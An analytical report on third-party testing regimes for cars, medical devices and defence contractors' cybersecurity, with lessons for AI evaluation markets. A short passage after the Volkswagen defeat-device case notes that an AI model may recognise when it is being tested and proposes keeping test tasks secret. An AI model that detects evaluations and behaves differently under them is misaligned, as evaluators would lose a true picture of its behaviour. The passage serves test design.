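In Europe, an authority must approve each model of car before sale, while the United States lets carmakers certify their own cars. This is the reverse of electrical safety, where Europe lets makers of most goods vouch for their own products. The United States and Europe both have detailed car safety standards, so comparing them gives some idea of what requiring outside testing adds to a standard.

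### American self-certification

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. The first federal standard, on seat belts, took effect on 1 March 1967, according to a guide from the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the system works:

1. The regulator issues a standard that sets a level of performance and the tests that demonstrate it.
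2. The maker satisfies itself that the car complies, certifies it and starts selling it.
3. Each year the regulator picks a sample of models, buys the cars from ordinary dealers and sends them to independent laboratories.
4. If a car appears to fail, the maker can examine it, review the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. The regulator may then open an investigation, which can end in a recall.

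The regulator has run these tests since 1968 and uses contractors for all of them. It gives the contractors step-by-step procedures, check sheets and a reporting format, so a laboratory that wants the work can see what it must be able to do. Laboratories take the contracts even though the regulator can change a procedure at any time without notice.

Carmakers don't have to use NHTSA's test procedures. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the procedures govern its own testing, and that carmakers needn't design cars so that the agency can run those tests on them. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for American carmakers, calls the system "trust-but verify" and says carmakers leave a wide margin for error when they test. The standards therefore lead to a lot of testing, but carmakers can do it in their own laboratories. Private centres such as NATC (*Automotive FMVSS Testing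 and Compliance*) compete for the work that carmakers choose to send out.

### European type approval

Type approval is permission to sell a product model, which an authority gives after testing. *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from the European road safety group ETSC, presents type approval as the main difference between the EU and US systems. The EU's current rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2018/858*.

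1. The maker applies to the approval authority of one EU country and supplies technical documents.
2. A technical service, which is a testing body that the authority has designated, tests sample vehicles or supervises the tests.
3. The authority reviews the results, checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the samples, and grants the approval.
4. The maker can then sell the model throughout the EU and issues a certificate of conformity with each car. The authority continues to check production.

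Technical services resemble the notified bodies that certify medical devices, except that a public authority makes the final decision.

This mandate guarantees work for outside testers, but not that they will build laboratories. The regulation separates technical services that test in their own facilities from those that supervise tests in somebody else's, including the maker's. A supervising service needs good engineers but hardly any equipment. A law requiring third-party AI testing could have the same effect. If evaluators could comply by watching a developer run its own tests, the law would give them a reason to hire staff but not to build independent test suites.

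| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| When an outsider checks | After sales begin, on a sample | Before sales begin, on every type |
| Who normally hires the tester | The regulator | The maker |
| Work the tester can count on | Government contracts | Approval of each new type |
| Work the tester has to compete with makers' own laboratories for | Nearly all development and certification testing | Development testing |

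The difference is hard to quantify. Large European testing groups such as TÜV SÜD and DEKRA also earn money from inspecting cars already on the road and from work outside the car industry, so their size is a poor measure of the effect of type approval. Europe's mandate probably produces more outside testing, because makers can't opt out. But third-party laboratories can survive without a mandate on makers if the regulator buys tests itself, as in the American system. Those laboratories also gain nothing by passing a bad car, since the maker neither chooses nor pays them. This arrangement is similar to the reform that worked in Gujarat.

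### Ratings that nobody has to pass

In 1979 NHTSA began publishing the results of crashing cars into a barrier at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than its safety standard required. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began rating cars in crash tests in 1995. Euro NCAP, whose backers include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, followed in 1997. No law requires cars to score well in any of these programs. Carmakers complained that Euro NCAP's criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo earned four stars within months.

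Safety ratings create work for laboratories beyond the official crash tests. A carmaker that wants five stars rehearses the test during development, often many times, and may hire an outside laboratory to do it. Unlike a company seeking a certificate, the carmaker gains nothing from a lenient laboratory, because the official test would still reveal any weaknesses the rehearsals missed.

Euro NCAP (2026) lists 11 approved laboratories in Europe and three in China. Some firms have reorganised to qualify. In Austria, ALP.Lab had experience testing crash-avoidance systems and TECCON ran crash tests, so they partnered as Safety Labs Austria to offer Euro NCAP both. When ratings for heavy trucks increased demand, Euro NCAP approved DEKRA and Transpolis, whose French site began testing vehicles in 2018. Most of the approved laboratories already had other customers, so these approvals are better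 evidence of firms adding equipment and services than of investors founding new laboratories.

Euro NCAP also tells laboratories when its tests will change. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* describes a November 2022 roadmap that runs to 2030, with new protocols in 2026 and 2029. The 2026 revision is the largest since 2009, and Euro NCAP (2025) plans to update the protocols every three years.

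Suppose a test rig costs €3m and becomes useless when the protocol changes. With a revision every three years, a laboratory that buys at the start of a cycle needs to earn €1m a year to recover the cost, ignoring interest. If the protocol instead has a one-in-three chance of changing each year, the rig still lasts three years on average, but a third of buyers have only one year to earn the €3m. A bank would much rather lend under the fixed timetable, because the rig's useful life is easier to plan for.

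That only works if the organisation keeps to its dates. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed changes to the American ratings that the agency had promised for the 2026 model year. Any laboratory that had bought equipment for the original date had to wait for the work. According to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*, a summary of the agency's 2026 proposal, the new schedule starts some items as late as 2035 and 2036, which seems too far off to justify ordering equipment now.

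Three years is also too long between revisions of a frontier AI test, given how quickly models outgrew METR's tasks. But an AI standards body could revise its tests every six months and still publish the revision dates.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

On 18 September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected when they were undergoing an official emissions test. The test was detectable because cars ran on rollers through a published pattern of speeds, with the steering wheel hardly moving. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

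Researchers at West Virginia University, who weren't part of either continent's approval system, had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. A laboratory that followed the official procedure perfectly would have passed the cars.

For emissions, unlike crash safety, the United States also requires a government certificate before sale, and Volkswagen deceived both systems. The case therefore doesn't show that self-certification works better than type approval, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The larger difference came afterwards, when American authorities were able to impose much higher costs. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7bn to settle claims over its smaller diesel engines in the United States.

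In Europe the scandal drew attention to the people doing the checking. A maker could apply in whichever EU country it liked, and the quality of supervision varied. The Commission had already noticed the problem, according to European Accreditation, which represents Europe's accreditation bodies. The European Union's stated reasons for the 2018 regulation include the need to harmonise how national authorities and technical services work. The regulation, which has applied since September 2020, made several changes:

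- Technical services face independent audits against strict criteria, as Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect* (2020) explains. They can use accreditation as an alternative to assessment by the approval authority.
- National authorities must check cars already on the market, with at least one check a year for every 40,000 new registrations.
- The Commission can test cars itself and fine makers up to €30,000 per car.
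- National authorities share information in a forum, which Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* describes as a way to improve governance of the system.

Europeans register roughly ten million new cars a year, so the minimum comes to about 250 checks a year, some of which involve only reviewing documents. This many checks is useful as a deterrent but wouldn't support many laboratories.

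A separate reform changed the test more. From September 2017, new car types had to pass an emissions test on real roads, where traffic and weather vary and the procedure is harder for software to recognise. Laboratories needed portable instruments for this, but their rollers remained useful because the indoor test continued.

An AI model may recognise a test even if its developer never intended it to. Publishing every detail of a test in advance helps laboratories plan, but it also helps the product pass for the wrong reasons. The road test suggests a compromise in which the date, equipment and kind of test are announced but the exact conditions vary. For AI, that would mean publishing the kinds of tasks an evaluator must be able to run while keeping the tasks themselves secret.

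### Automated driving without an agreed test

A crash test measures the forces on a dummy in one specified collision. Nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether software drives safely, since it can encounter far more traffic situations than anyone could stage. One way to deal with this is a safety case, the structured argument that UL 4600 calls for from makers. An assessor can look for flaws in the argument without a universal pass mark.

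In January 2025, NHTSA (2025) proposed relying on such assessors before the standards were ready. American standards are mostly designed around human drivers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The proposed voluntary programme, AV STEP, would have offered developers a route to exemptions, with an independent assessment required for each application. NHTSA said the relevant standards were at an "early stage" and that some overlapped or conflicted, so it left the assessor to decide which ones mattered and how fully the developer conformed to them. The assessor would also have examined the safety case, including the accuracy of the simulation tools.

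To limit conflicts of interest, the proposal barred assessors' fees from depending on the outcome. Applicants had to disclose any other assessments they had started, so that the agency could spot a developer shopping for a favourable one. The report had to describe any restrictions on the assessor's access. A favourable assessment didn't guarantee admission. Most of these rules would transfer to AI evaluation with little change.

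NHTSA withdrew the programme on 26 June 2026, before it had started, because it expected "minimal" participation. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that commenters had also raised concerns about the independent assessors. But the industry's main complaint was the burden of reporting, so the programme's failure isn't clear evidence of weak demand for assessments.

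The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers, asked what would make a third-party assessor acceptable and doubted that independent bodies could do the work. It wanted the programme to lead to an objective standard to which carmakers could certify their own vehicles. If that happens, the regulator will lose its best reason for using outside assessors. Investors in American assessment firms could therefore reasonably worry more about a finished standard than an unfinished one.

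Other countries are closer to common rules. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two sets of requirements for automated driving, one for countries that use type approval and one, a global technical regulation, that countries with self-certification can also use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the global regulation took roughly ten years to finalise and relies on a safety case instead of a single measure of performance. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and show that their virtual tests are credible (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)).

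The type-approval version isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Even then, assessors will have to use a lot of judgement. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework. The United States is working on its own requirements for how automated vehicles behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

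### Who invested anyway

Many firms invested before the standards were settled. HORIBA MIRA, a British laboratory, built a site with physical and virtual environments for testing automated vehicles. In the United States, Applied Intuition, which began by selling simulation software to developers of automated vehicles, raised money in June 2025 at a valuation of $15bn, although by then it also sold other software. Axios' *Companies look to define safety guidelines for self-driving cars* (2019) found companies developing safety metrics and validation methods in the hope that theirs would become the industry standard. The theory of early entry predicts this behavior.

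One small firm did influence a standard. Philip Koopman, the main author of UL 4600, co-founded Edge Case Research. Gatik, a driverless-truck company, later hired that firm and TÜV SÜD to review its safety. In October 2024, Gatik promised not to launch driverless operations until its systems had passed, according to Transport Topics' *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit*. The reviewers examined more than 700 safety elements. Waymo (2025) then had TÜV SÜD audit its safety case and the remote staff who assist its cars.

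No federal law required either review. FreightWaves' *Third-party validation* says outside checks are becoming a condition of entry to driverless trucking, because customers and the public don't trust companies' own claims. Voluntary filings with the regulator don't seem to provide that trust, since some "read like marketing brochures", according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025). Still, a few well-publicised audits fall far short of a market that could support many specialist assessors.

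The larger investors mostly had other uses for what they built. Euro NCAP uses HORIBA MIRA's automated-driving site for its official tests of crash-avoidance systems. Simulation firms sell to developers who need the software even if no regulator asks for results, and TÜV SÜD can move engineers between industries. This fits the theory that investment in reusable assets goes ahead while standards are unsettled, though public funding and optimism about driverless cars also helped. AI evaluators that specialise in one developer's models have no other customer like Euro NCAP for the same equipment.

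## Medical devices: stricter rules and a shortage of certifiers

In 2017 the European Union set out in detail what certifiers of medical devices must be able to do, and it still legally required makers of riskier devices to hire one. When the new rules took effect four years later, only about 20 certifiers had qualified to apply them, compared with about 80 certifiers before the EU began tightening its rules. Clear requirements and guaranteed customers were evidently not enough to produce the needed capacity on time.

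### How a notified body certifies a device

A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that an EU country has named to check products before sale. Makers of most low-risk devices, such as sticking plasters, can certify their own products, but riskier devices, from hearing aids to pacemakers, need a certificate from a notified body.

1. The maker chooses a notified body that is authorised for that kind of device and signs a contract.
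2. Auditors examine the maker's quality system, which covers matters such as how it buys materials and handles complaints.
3. Specialists read the technical file, including test reports and clinical evidence. They read the file for every device in the highest risk class, but often only a sample of files for medium-risk devices.
4. For certain high-risk devices, a panel of outside experts also gives an opinion.
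5. The notified body issues certificates that last up to five years. It audits the maker every year in the meantime and visits at least once without warning.

Notified bodies mostly assess tests that the manufacturer ran or commissioned, and seldom test devices themselves. Their capacity therefore consists largely of trained staff.

The maker pays the notified body and can hire one from any EU country. The authority that named the body supervises it, and under the new rules, experts from the European Commission and other countries also help assess it.

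### The breast implant scandal

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had approval to fill its breast implants with medical-grade silicone but used cheaper industrial silicone in many. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system since 1997. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance and didn't test the implants. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

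Courts disagreed about how much TÜV Rheinland should have done. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a company's business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found the firm negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was a victim of PIP's fraud.

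An AI evaluator could face the same uncertainty if a developer deceived it. A standard that listed the required checks would help by indicating which failures the evaluator is responsible for.

The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) says the scandal harmed thousands of women and put the whole system under scrutiny. Certain metal hip joints and surgical meshes had also caused safety problems. By their own account, notified bodies differed widely in how thoroughly they examined clinical evidence. This distorted competition between manufacturers and gave those with weak evidence a reason to look for a lenient notified body.

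The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 was the main response. It required makers to provide stronger clinical evidence and every notified body to qualify again under stricter criteria. A companion regulation did the same for diagnostic tests such as those for HIV.

### Capacity before and after the change

The number of notified bodies for devices had already fallen from about 80 to fewer than 60 before the new regulation applied, after the EU tightened its supervision of them in 2013. Some of those that left probably did poor work, so the fall overstates the loss of useful capacity.

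Far fewer notified bodies could issue certificates under the new regulation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) calls the number "very low" and says it created bottlenecks. The shortage was worse for diagnostic tests, because most had never needed a notified body before. MedTech Europe (2023), which represents manufacturers, counted seven notified bodies for diagnostics in October 2022, fewer than half of those that had applied.

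The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) regularly surveys notified bodies. The figures below come from its latest report, except for the 2021 count of notified bodies. The figures for applications and certificates are running totals and exclude diagnostic tests.

| | Notified bodies | Applications | Certificates |
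|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | About 20 | 2,721 | 340 |
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The difference between the number of applications and the number of certificates doesn't show how many applications are still waiting. The applications include requests to change existing certificates and applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and one application can lead to several certificates. Some notified bodies have also changed how they count.

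Capacity grew faster than the number of notified bodies. They issued about 66 certificates a month in the 11 months after May 2021 and about 486 a month in the year to February 2026. Monthly output rose sevenfold, while the number of notified bodies rose by a factor of about 2.6. These figures overstate the growth in capacity because few reviews could have finished in the first year, but the existing organisations evidently expanded too. Counting AI evaluators could be misleading in the same way, since one large firm may do more testing than ten small ones.

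Certification is still slow. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months from signing a contract to issuing certificates for both the quality system and the product, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months.

The cost is also hard to predict. Notified bodies have to publish their standard fees, but they typically charge by the hour, at a few hundred euros, and a maker doesn't know how many hours its file will take. In April, the European Commission (2026) drafted implementing rules on how notified bodies should prepare quotations, and noted that the bodies' procedures for setting timelines vary.

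### Four postponements

The EU responded to the shortage, and to the pandemic, by moving its deadlines.

| Date of change | What moved |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | The start of the device regulation, from May 2020 to May 2021 |
| January 2022 | Deadlines for existing diagnostic tests, from May 2024 at the latest to between 2025 and 2027 |
| March 2023 | The deadline for existing devices, from May 2024 to December 2027 or December 2028, depending on risk |
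| June 2024 | Deadlines for existing diagnostic tests again, to between December 2027 and December 2029 |

The extensions kept useful devices on the market, but they also favoured companies that had waited. A maker that paid for certification in time for May 2024 did so years before a competitor that did nothing had to. After a second or third extension, companies have good reason to doubt the next deadline, and a notified body that hired early risks its clients putting off the work.

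The 2023 extension dealt with part of this problem by covering only makers that applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed a contract by September 2024. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, compared with 2,578 in the previous four months. Signed contracts rose from 12,324 in February to 17,729 in October.

Notified bodies therefore had signed contracts for work they could spread over several years, which is a much better basis for hiring staff than a forecast of demand. A law requiring AI audits could likewise set an early deadline for signing a contract with an evaluator and a later one for finishing the audit.

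### Three causes of the shortage

Every existing notified body had to apply for a new authorisation, called re-designation, before it could issue certificates under the new rules. Citeline's *No Quick Fix When It Comes To EU Medtech Notified Body Designations* describes a 15-step process and reports that some future notified bodies might not be able to issue certificates until March 2023, almost six years after the regulation became law. The British arm of BSI, a large certification firm, received the first new authorisation in January 2019, about 14 months after applications opened. It later lost its status because of Brexit, as did the other British notified bodies.

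Re-designation is a sunk cost that falls most heavily on small organisations. Suppose it costs €2m in staff time and preparation. A notified body that earns €5m a year from devices, after other costs, recovers this in about five months, while one that earns €200,000 needs ten years. It would make sense for the smaller body to leave, even if it does good work and nobody doubts that the rules will last.

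The process is still slow. In its evaluation of October 2025, eight years after applications opened, the Commission counted 12 pending applications for devices and six for diagnostics. This suggests that organisations want to enter the market but can't yet.

The regulation left many details to later documents. The EU listed the first harmonised standards under it in July 2021, two months after it took effect. By October 2025, the two regulations had 38 harmonised standards and more than 100 guidance documents. Until these appeared, makers had to guess what evidence would satisfy a reviewer, and reviewers in different countries could reach different conclusions. Stern found that American approvals got faster once the FDA published its criteria, so late guidance plausibly lengthened the European wait, though it is hard to say by how much.

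**A surge of demand.** The stricter requirements applied to devices already on sale as well as new ones, so thousands of products needed new certificates at about the same time. Roughly 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, about 17,000 of them in the last five months. In the five months to March 2023, notified bodies issued about 190 new certificates a month. Replacing all the old ones at that rate would have taken more than nine years.

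Re-designation probably explains most of the shortage in 2021, since the missing organisations could do nothing until they had permission, but it explains less of the later delay. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, BSI said its published lead times showed that it had capacity in most technical areas. BSI, which kept a notified body in the Netherlands, has an interest in attracting customers, but other evidence also suggests that the makers' files contributed to the delay. IPN reported that makers accounted for 58% of the time between contract and certificate, and that the most common reason for refusing an application was that it was incomplete. Citeline's *TEAM-NB Survey Shows Slow But Promising Progress Towards MDR/IVDR Certification* likewise blames makers for submitting the wrong documents.

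Late guidance may explain some of those bad files, so the causes overlap. The European case still shows that a settled standard can shrink capacity at first, because existing testers lose their approval faster than they can regain it. The criteria for notified bodies were settled in 2017, but nobody had yet been through the process of showing that they met them. MET, the Baltimore electrical laboratory, similarly waited 15 years for official recognition to apply standards that already existed.

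An AI regulator could avoid some of this by recognising existing evaluators provisionally and reassessing them over several years. A bad evaluator might keep working in the meantime. That risk seems acceptable for a customer-service chatbot, but much less so for a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

### The plan to loosen the rules

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify both regulations. It concluded that the rules were making devices safer but often at disproportionate cost, and that some makers were dropping products. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY that found more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges.

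The proposal would change the work of notified bodies considerably:

- Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would review devices periodically, depending on their risk.
- For medium-risk devices, notified bodies would examine fewer technical files.
- Auditors could work remotely, and could visit every two years if a maker had no safety problems.
- Surprise visits would happen only when there was a specific reason for one.
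- Small makers would pay lower fees, and the Commission could set the level and structure of fees.

The Commission estimates that the simplification measures would save more than €3bn a year. It didn't carry out a full impact assessment, saying that there were no viable alternatives and the matter was urgent.

The change to surprise visits is the strangest, given the PIP fraud. The German courts did not think PIP's auditors had any specific reason for suspicion that they should have acted on. Under the proposal, auditors might again make no surprise visit to a company committing a similar fraud until somebody else discovered it.

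Notified bodies, which would lose work, have objected. The TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned on 3 December 2026 that exemptions from the EU's AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Team-NB (2026), the European association of notified bodies, wants makers to earn lighter oversight by complying well.

The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform the same day. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee kept most of the Commission's text, with some changes. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states must agree on a common text before the rules change.

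For investors, the episode is an example of the risk of reversal that Rodrik described. An organisation that spent several years and a lot of money qualifying under the 2017 rules may now get less compulsory work from each client. Fee controls could be a larger threat. If the Commission set fees below the cost of a careful review, notified bodies would have to leave the market or do less careful reviews, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. The reform may still be right, because a rule that drives useful devices off the market also harms patients. But certifiers that invested in meeting the original rules bear part of the cost of starting with rules that were too heavy.

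### The American programme that few makers used

In the United States, the FDA normally reviews devices itself. For most lower-risk devices that need review, the maker submits a 510(k), a file meant to show that the new device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Since the late 1990s, makers have been able to send eligible files to an outside reviewer accredited by the FDA. The reviewer makes a recommendation, and the FDA then has 30 days to decide.

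The outside reviewers have what AI evaluators are asking for. The FDA accredits them, they apply the same legal test as the agency's own staff, and every maker of an eligible device must get a review from either them or the FDA. Yet in recent years makers have used them for only a few per cent of the more than 3,000 files submitted annually.

Price was one reason. The FDA charged $4,690 for a standard 510(k) review in the 2017 fiscal year, and outside reviewers generally charged more. A maker that uses an outside reviewer doesn't pay the FDA's fee. If the reviewer charged $12,000 and saved two months, the maker would pay an extra $7,310, which would be worthwhile if each additional month of sales were worth more than $3,655.

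But makers couldn't count on saving the two months, because FDA staff often reviewed the file again and asked further questions. In the example, a repeat review that took two months would cancel the time saving the maker had paid $7,310 for, even if the outside reviewer had done excellent work.

The programme's limited scope also kept demand down. It long excluded devices that sustain life, stay permanently in the body or need clinical data. Outside expertise might have been most valuable for these devices, although a regulator also has most reason to want its own staff involved in reviewing them. Because outside reviewers could compete only for the simpler files, they had little reason to invest in specialists.

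Congress and the FDA have tried to repair the programme. In a 2017 agreement with the industry, the FDA agreed to stop routine repeat reviews, and it published a plan for doing so in 2018. It also promised to train and audit the reviewers and to publish figures on their performance. In 2020 it issued guidance on which devices were eligible and how it would judge a reviewer's work.

The FDA's own fee has since risen to about $26,000, which should help more than any of this. The outside reviewer in the example would now cost less than the FDA, even if it saved no time. But outside review is still uncommon, and many small businesses have little reason to switch to it because they pay only a quarter of the FDA's standard fee.

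The programme is some of the best evidence that missing standards are not the only obstacle to third-party testing. It had accredited reviewers and a mature market, but investors had little reason to fund reviewers because device makers could get the same decision directly from the regulator, often for less money. The comparison with AI isn't exact, since no American agency reviews every AI model before release. A closer equivalent to the regulator's review is a free test from a government institute, which a developer may well prefer to a paid one.

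### One audit for several countries

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) offers device makers a clearer benefit. A company that sells devices in several countries may face a separate inspection of its quality system for each of them. Under MDSAP, an approved auditing organisation does one audit, and the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the report. The programme began as a pilot in 2014 and started full operation in 2017.

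The audit covers ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, and each country's additional requirements. Auditors follow the same sequence of tasks and grade failures on the same scale, so a regulator in Tokyo can interpret a report written for a factory in Ohio. Several of the auditing organisations, including BSI and TÜV SÜD, are also notified bodies in Europe, so they can use many of the same staff for both kinds of work.

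Regulators use the report in different ways. The FDA accepts it in place of its routine inspections, but still inspects when it suspects a problem and decides for itself whether to allow new devices, so it gives up little control. The maker may have one visit instead of several, which is worth paying for even if the audit finds nothing.

In January 2019 Canada made MDSAP the only accepted audit for makers of all but the lowest-risk devices sold there. Participation grew from hundreds of sites to thousands around that time, and many makers probably joined to keep selling in Canada, not just for convenience. A company that had to join for Canada could then use its audit in the other four countries at little extra cost. Canada's mandate therefore helped build audit capacity that the other countries could use without mandates of their own.

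AI evaluation has no such arrangement yet. A developer that pays for an outside evaluation may still have to answer the same questions from a government institute, a large customer and an insurer, much as American device makers paid an outside reviewer and then went through the FDA's review anyway. Voluntary evaluation needs to give the developer something in return, such as fewer repeat tests, a faster decision or a lower insurance premium. A common standard makes this easier because each recipient can tell what the evaluator did, but the recipients also have to agree to accept the result. Canada, a fairly small market, started that process for medical devices, and a single large customer or regulator might be able to do the same for AI.

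## Defence contractors' cybersecurity: assessors and a rewritten standard

In 2020 the US Defense Department asked private firms to become accredited assessors for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and told them that defence contractors would have to hire them. It redesigned the scheme in 2021, took three more years to finish the rules, and in July 2026 suspended the requirement to hire assessors four months before it was due to start. The security requirements that assessors check hardly changed during this time. CMMC therefore helps to separate doubts about a standard from doubts about whether anyone will have to buy the test.

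### What it takes to become an assessor

Many defence contractors hold unclassified information that the government still wants protected, such as production data for weapons. For about a decade they have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, and for most of that time the Defense Department relied on their own word that they complied. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a 2022 review in which the department's inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all ten in breach.

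Under the current version of CMMC, contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves. Those with more sensitive defence information need an outside assessment every three years. The assessor reads policies and technical records, interviews staff and tests selected security measures. Government staff assess the few contractors at the top level.

Firms have to spend money before they can sell these assessments. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) lists 12 steps, including paying fees, getting insurance, undergoing background checks and hiring certified staff. The firm must also pass a government assessment against the same 110 requirements, and it fails if it misses any of them. About 80% of the authorised firms are small businesses, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits them. Defence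 contractors can charge some of their security costs to the government, but most assessors hold no defence contracts, so they can't.

### A similar test with far fewer customers

The first version of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose interim rule came out in September 2020, would have required nearly every defence contractor to get an outside assessment. PubKGroup's *CEO of CMMC AB Says Recruitment of Assessors Needs to be* put the number of contractors affected at 300,000 and reported that there weren't enough assessors.

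Contractors complained about the cost and complexity, and in November 2021 the department stopped the rollout and announced a simpler version. For a typical contractor with sensitive information, the department dropped the 20 practices it had added to NIST's 110, and it let most contractors assess themselves. It later estimated that roughly 80,000 companies would need an outside assessment (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*).

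The redesign therefore kept about 85% of the test, so a firm that had trained its staff on the first version could reuse most of the training. But it also removed nearly three-quarters of the expected customers.

The department had expected the new rules to take nine to 24 months. It proposed them in December 2023, and the rule establishing the programme took effect in December 2024, 37 months after the redesign. A second rule, which put CMMC into contracts, took effect on 10 November 2025. For the first year after that, contractors could mostly assess themselves, and widespread outside assessments were to start on 10 November 2026.

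### Who invested, and when

| Date | State of the rules | Authorised firms | Certified assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Not yet proposed | 48 | – |
| December 2025 | Both in force | 92 | 633 |
| July 2026 | Outside assessments suspended | 110 | Over 1,000 |

The first row comes from the inspector general, and the second from *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The third comes from The Cyber AB's *Statement on the Department of War's Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

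By September 2023, 48 firms had completed the process, although no contractor was yet required to hire them. The rewrite clearly didn't stop all investment, and some of these firms presumably hoped to gain from being early. But the count excludes any candidates that gave up after the 2021 redesign.

The inspector general's report of January 2025 mentions eight more firms authorised after the September 2023 count. If that figure was up to date, about one firm joined every two months while the rules were pending, and more than three a month joined in 2025. In the seven months to July 2026, the number of assessors rose by more than half and the number of firms by a fifth, so existing firms were evidently hiring, as Europe's notified bodies did.

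The value of waiting predicts this pattern, but the surge is better evidence for the effect of a mandate than of a test standard. NIST's requirements had been public all along, and the rules of 2024 and 2025 mainly settled who would have to pay for an assessment, and when.

The official approval process also slowed some firms down. In December 2025, 14 candidates had passed the government's assessment but were still waiting for authorisation, and another 14 were waiting to be assessed.

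### Too few assessors, or too few ready contractors

GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not assessed the risk of having too few assessors. Officials replied that this was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO pointed out that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the programme.

Observers disagreed about whether there was a shortage of assessors. In May, experts told ExecutiveGov that more were needed to reduce long waits and costs. Summit 7's *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review* calls the shortage a myth, because by April there were enough certified people for about 255 assessment teams. Summit 7 sells compliance services to contractors, so it gains if the requirement survives.

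If 80,000 companies each need an assessment every three years, that is about 26,700 a year, or two a week for each of the 255 teams. That looks unsustainable, though the department planned to phase in the requirement until late 2028, and The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by then. Contractors had obtained only about 2,000 certificates since early 2025, but most didn't need one yet, so that total is a poor measure of how many the assessors could have issued.

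Contractors were also unprepared. Poireault cites an October 2025 survey in which only 1% felt fully ready for an outside assessment. The survey came from CyberSheath, which sells help preparing for these assessments.

The dispute over price is easier to settle, because the two estimates measure different things. The department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, with about $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest to preparation and staff time. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that advocates for small firms, put the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) gives roughly this figure as the cost of an assessment, but according to CSIS it is the total, which can include new systems and security staff. The assessor's fee is about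 5% of that total, and much of the rest is the cost of meeting requirements that contractors were supposed to have met years ago.

### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the outside assessments and ordered a 60-day review. It blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" for driving innovative companies out of defence work (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). The Small Business Administration praised the decision, which followed months of talks between the two agencies (SBA, 2026). Contracting officers had to remove the assessments from both new and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

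CyberSheath's chief executive told Washington Technology, "No one saw this one coming." David Berteau, who used to run a trade association for government contractors, said that ten years of work had brought no progress and that contractors were back to assessing themselves.

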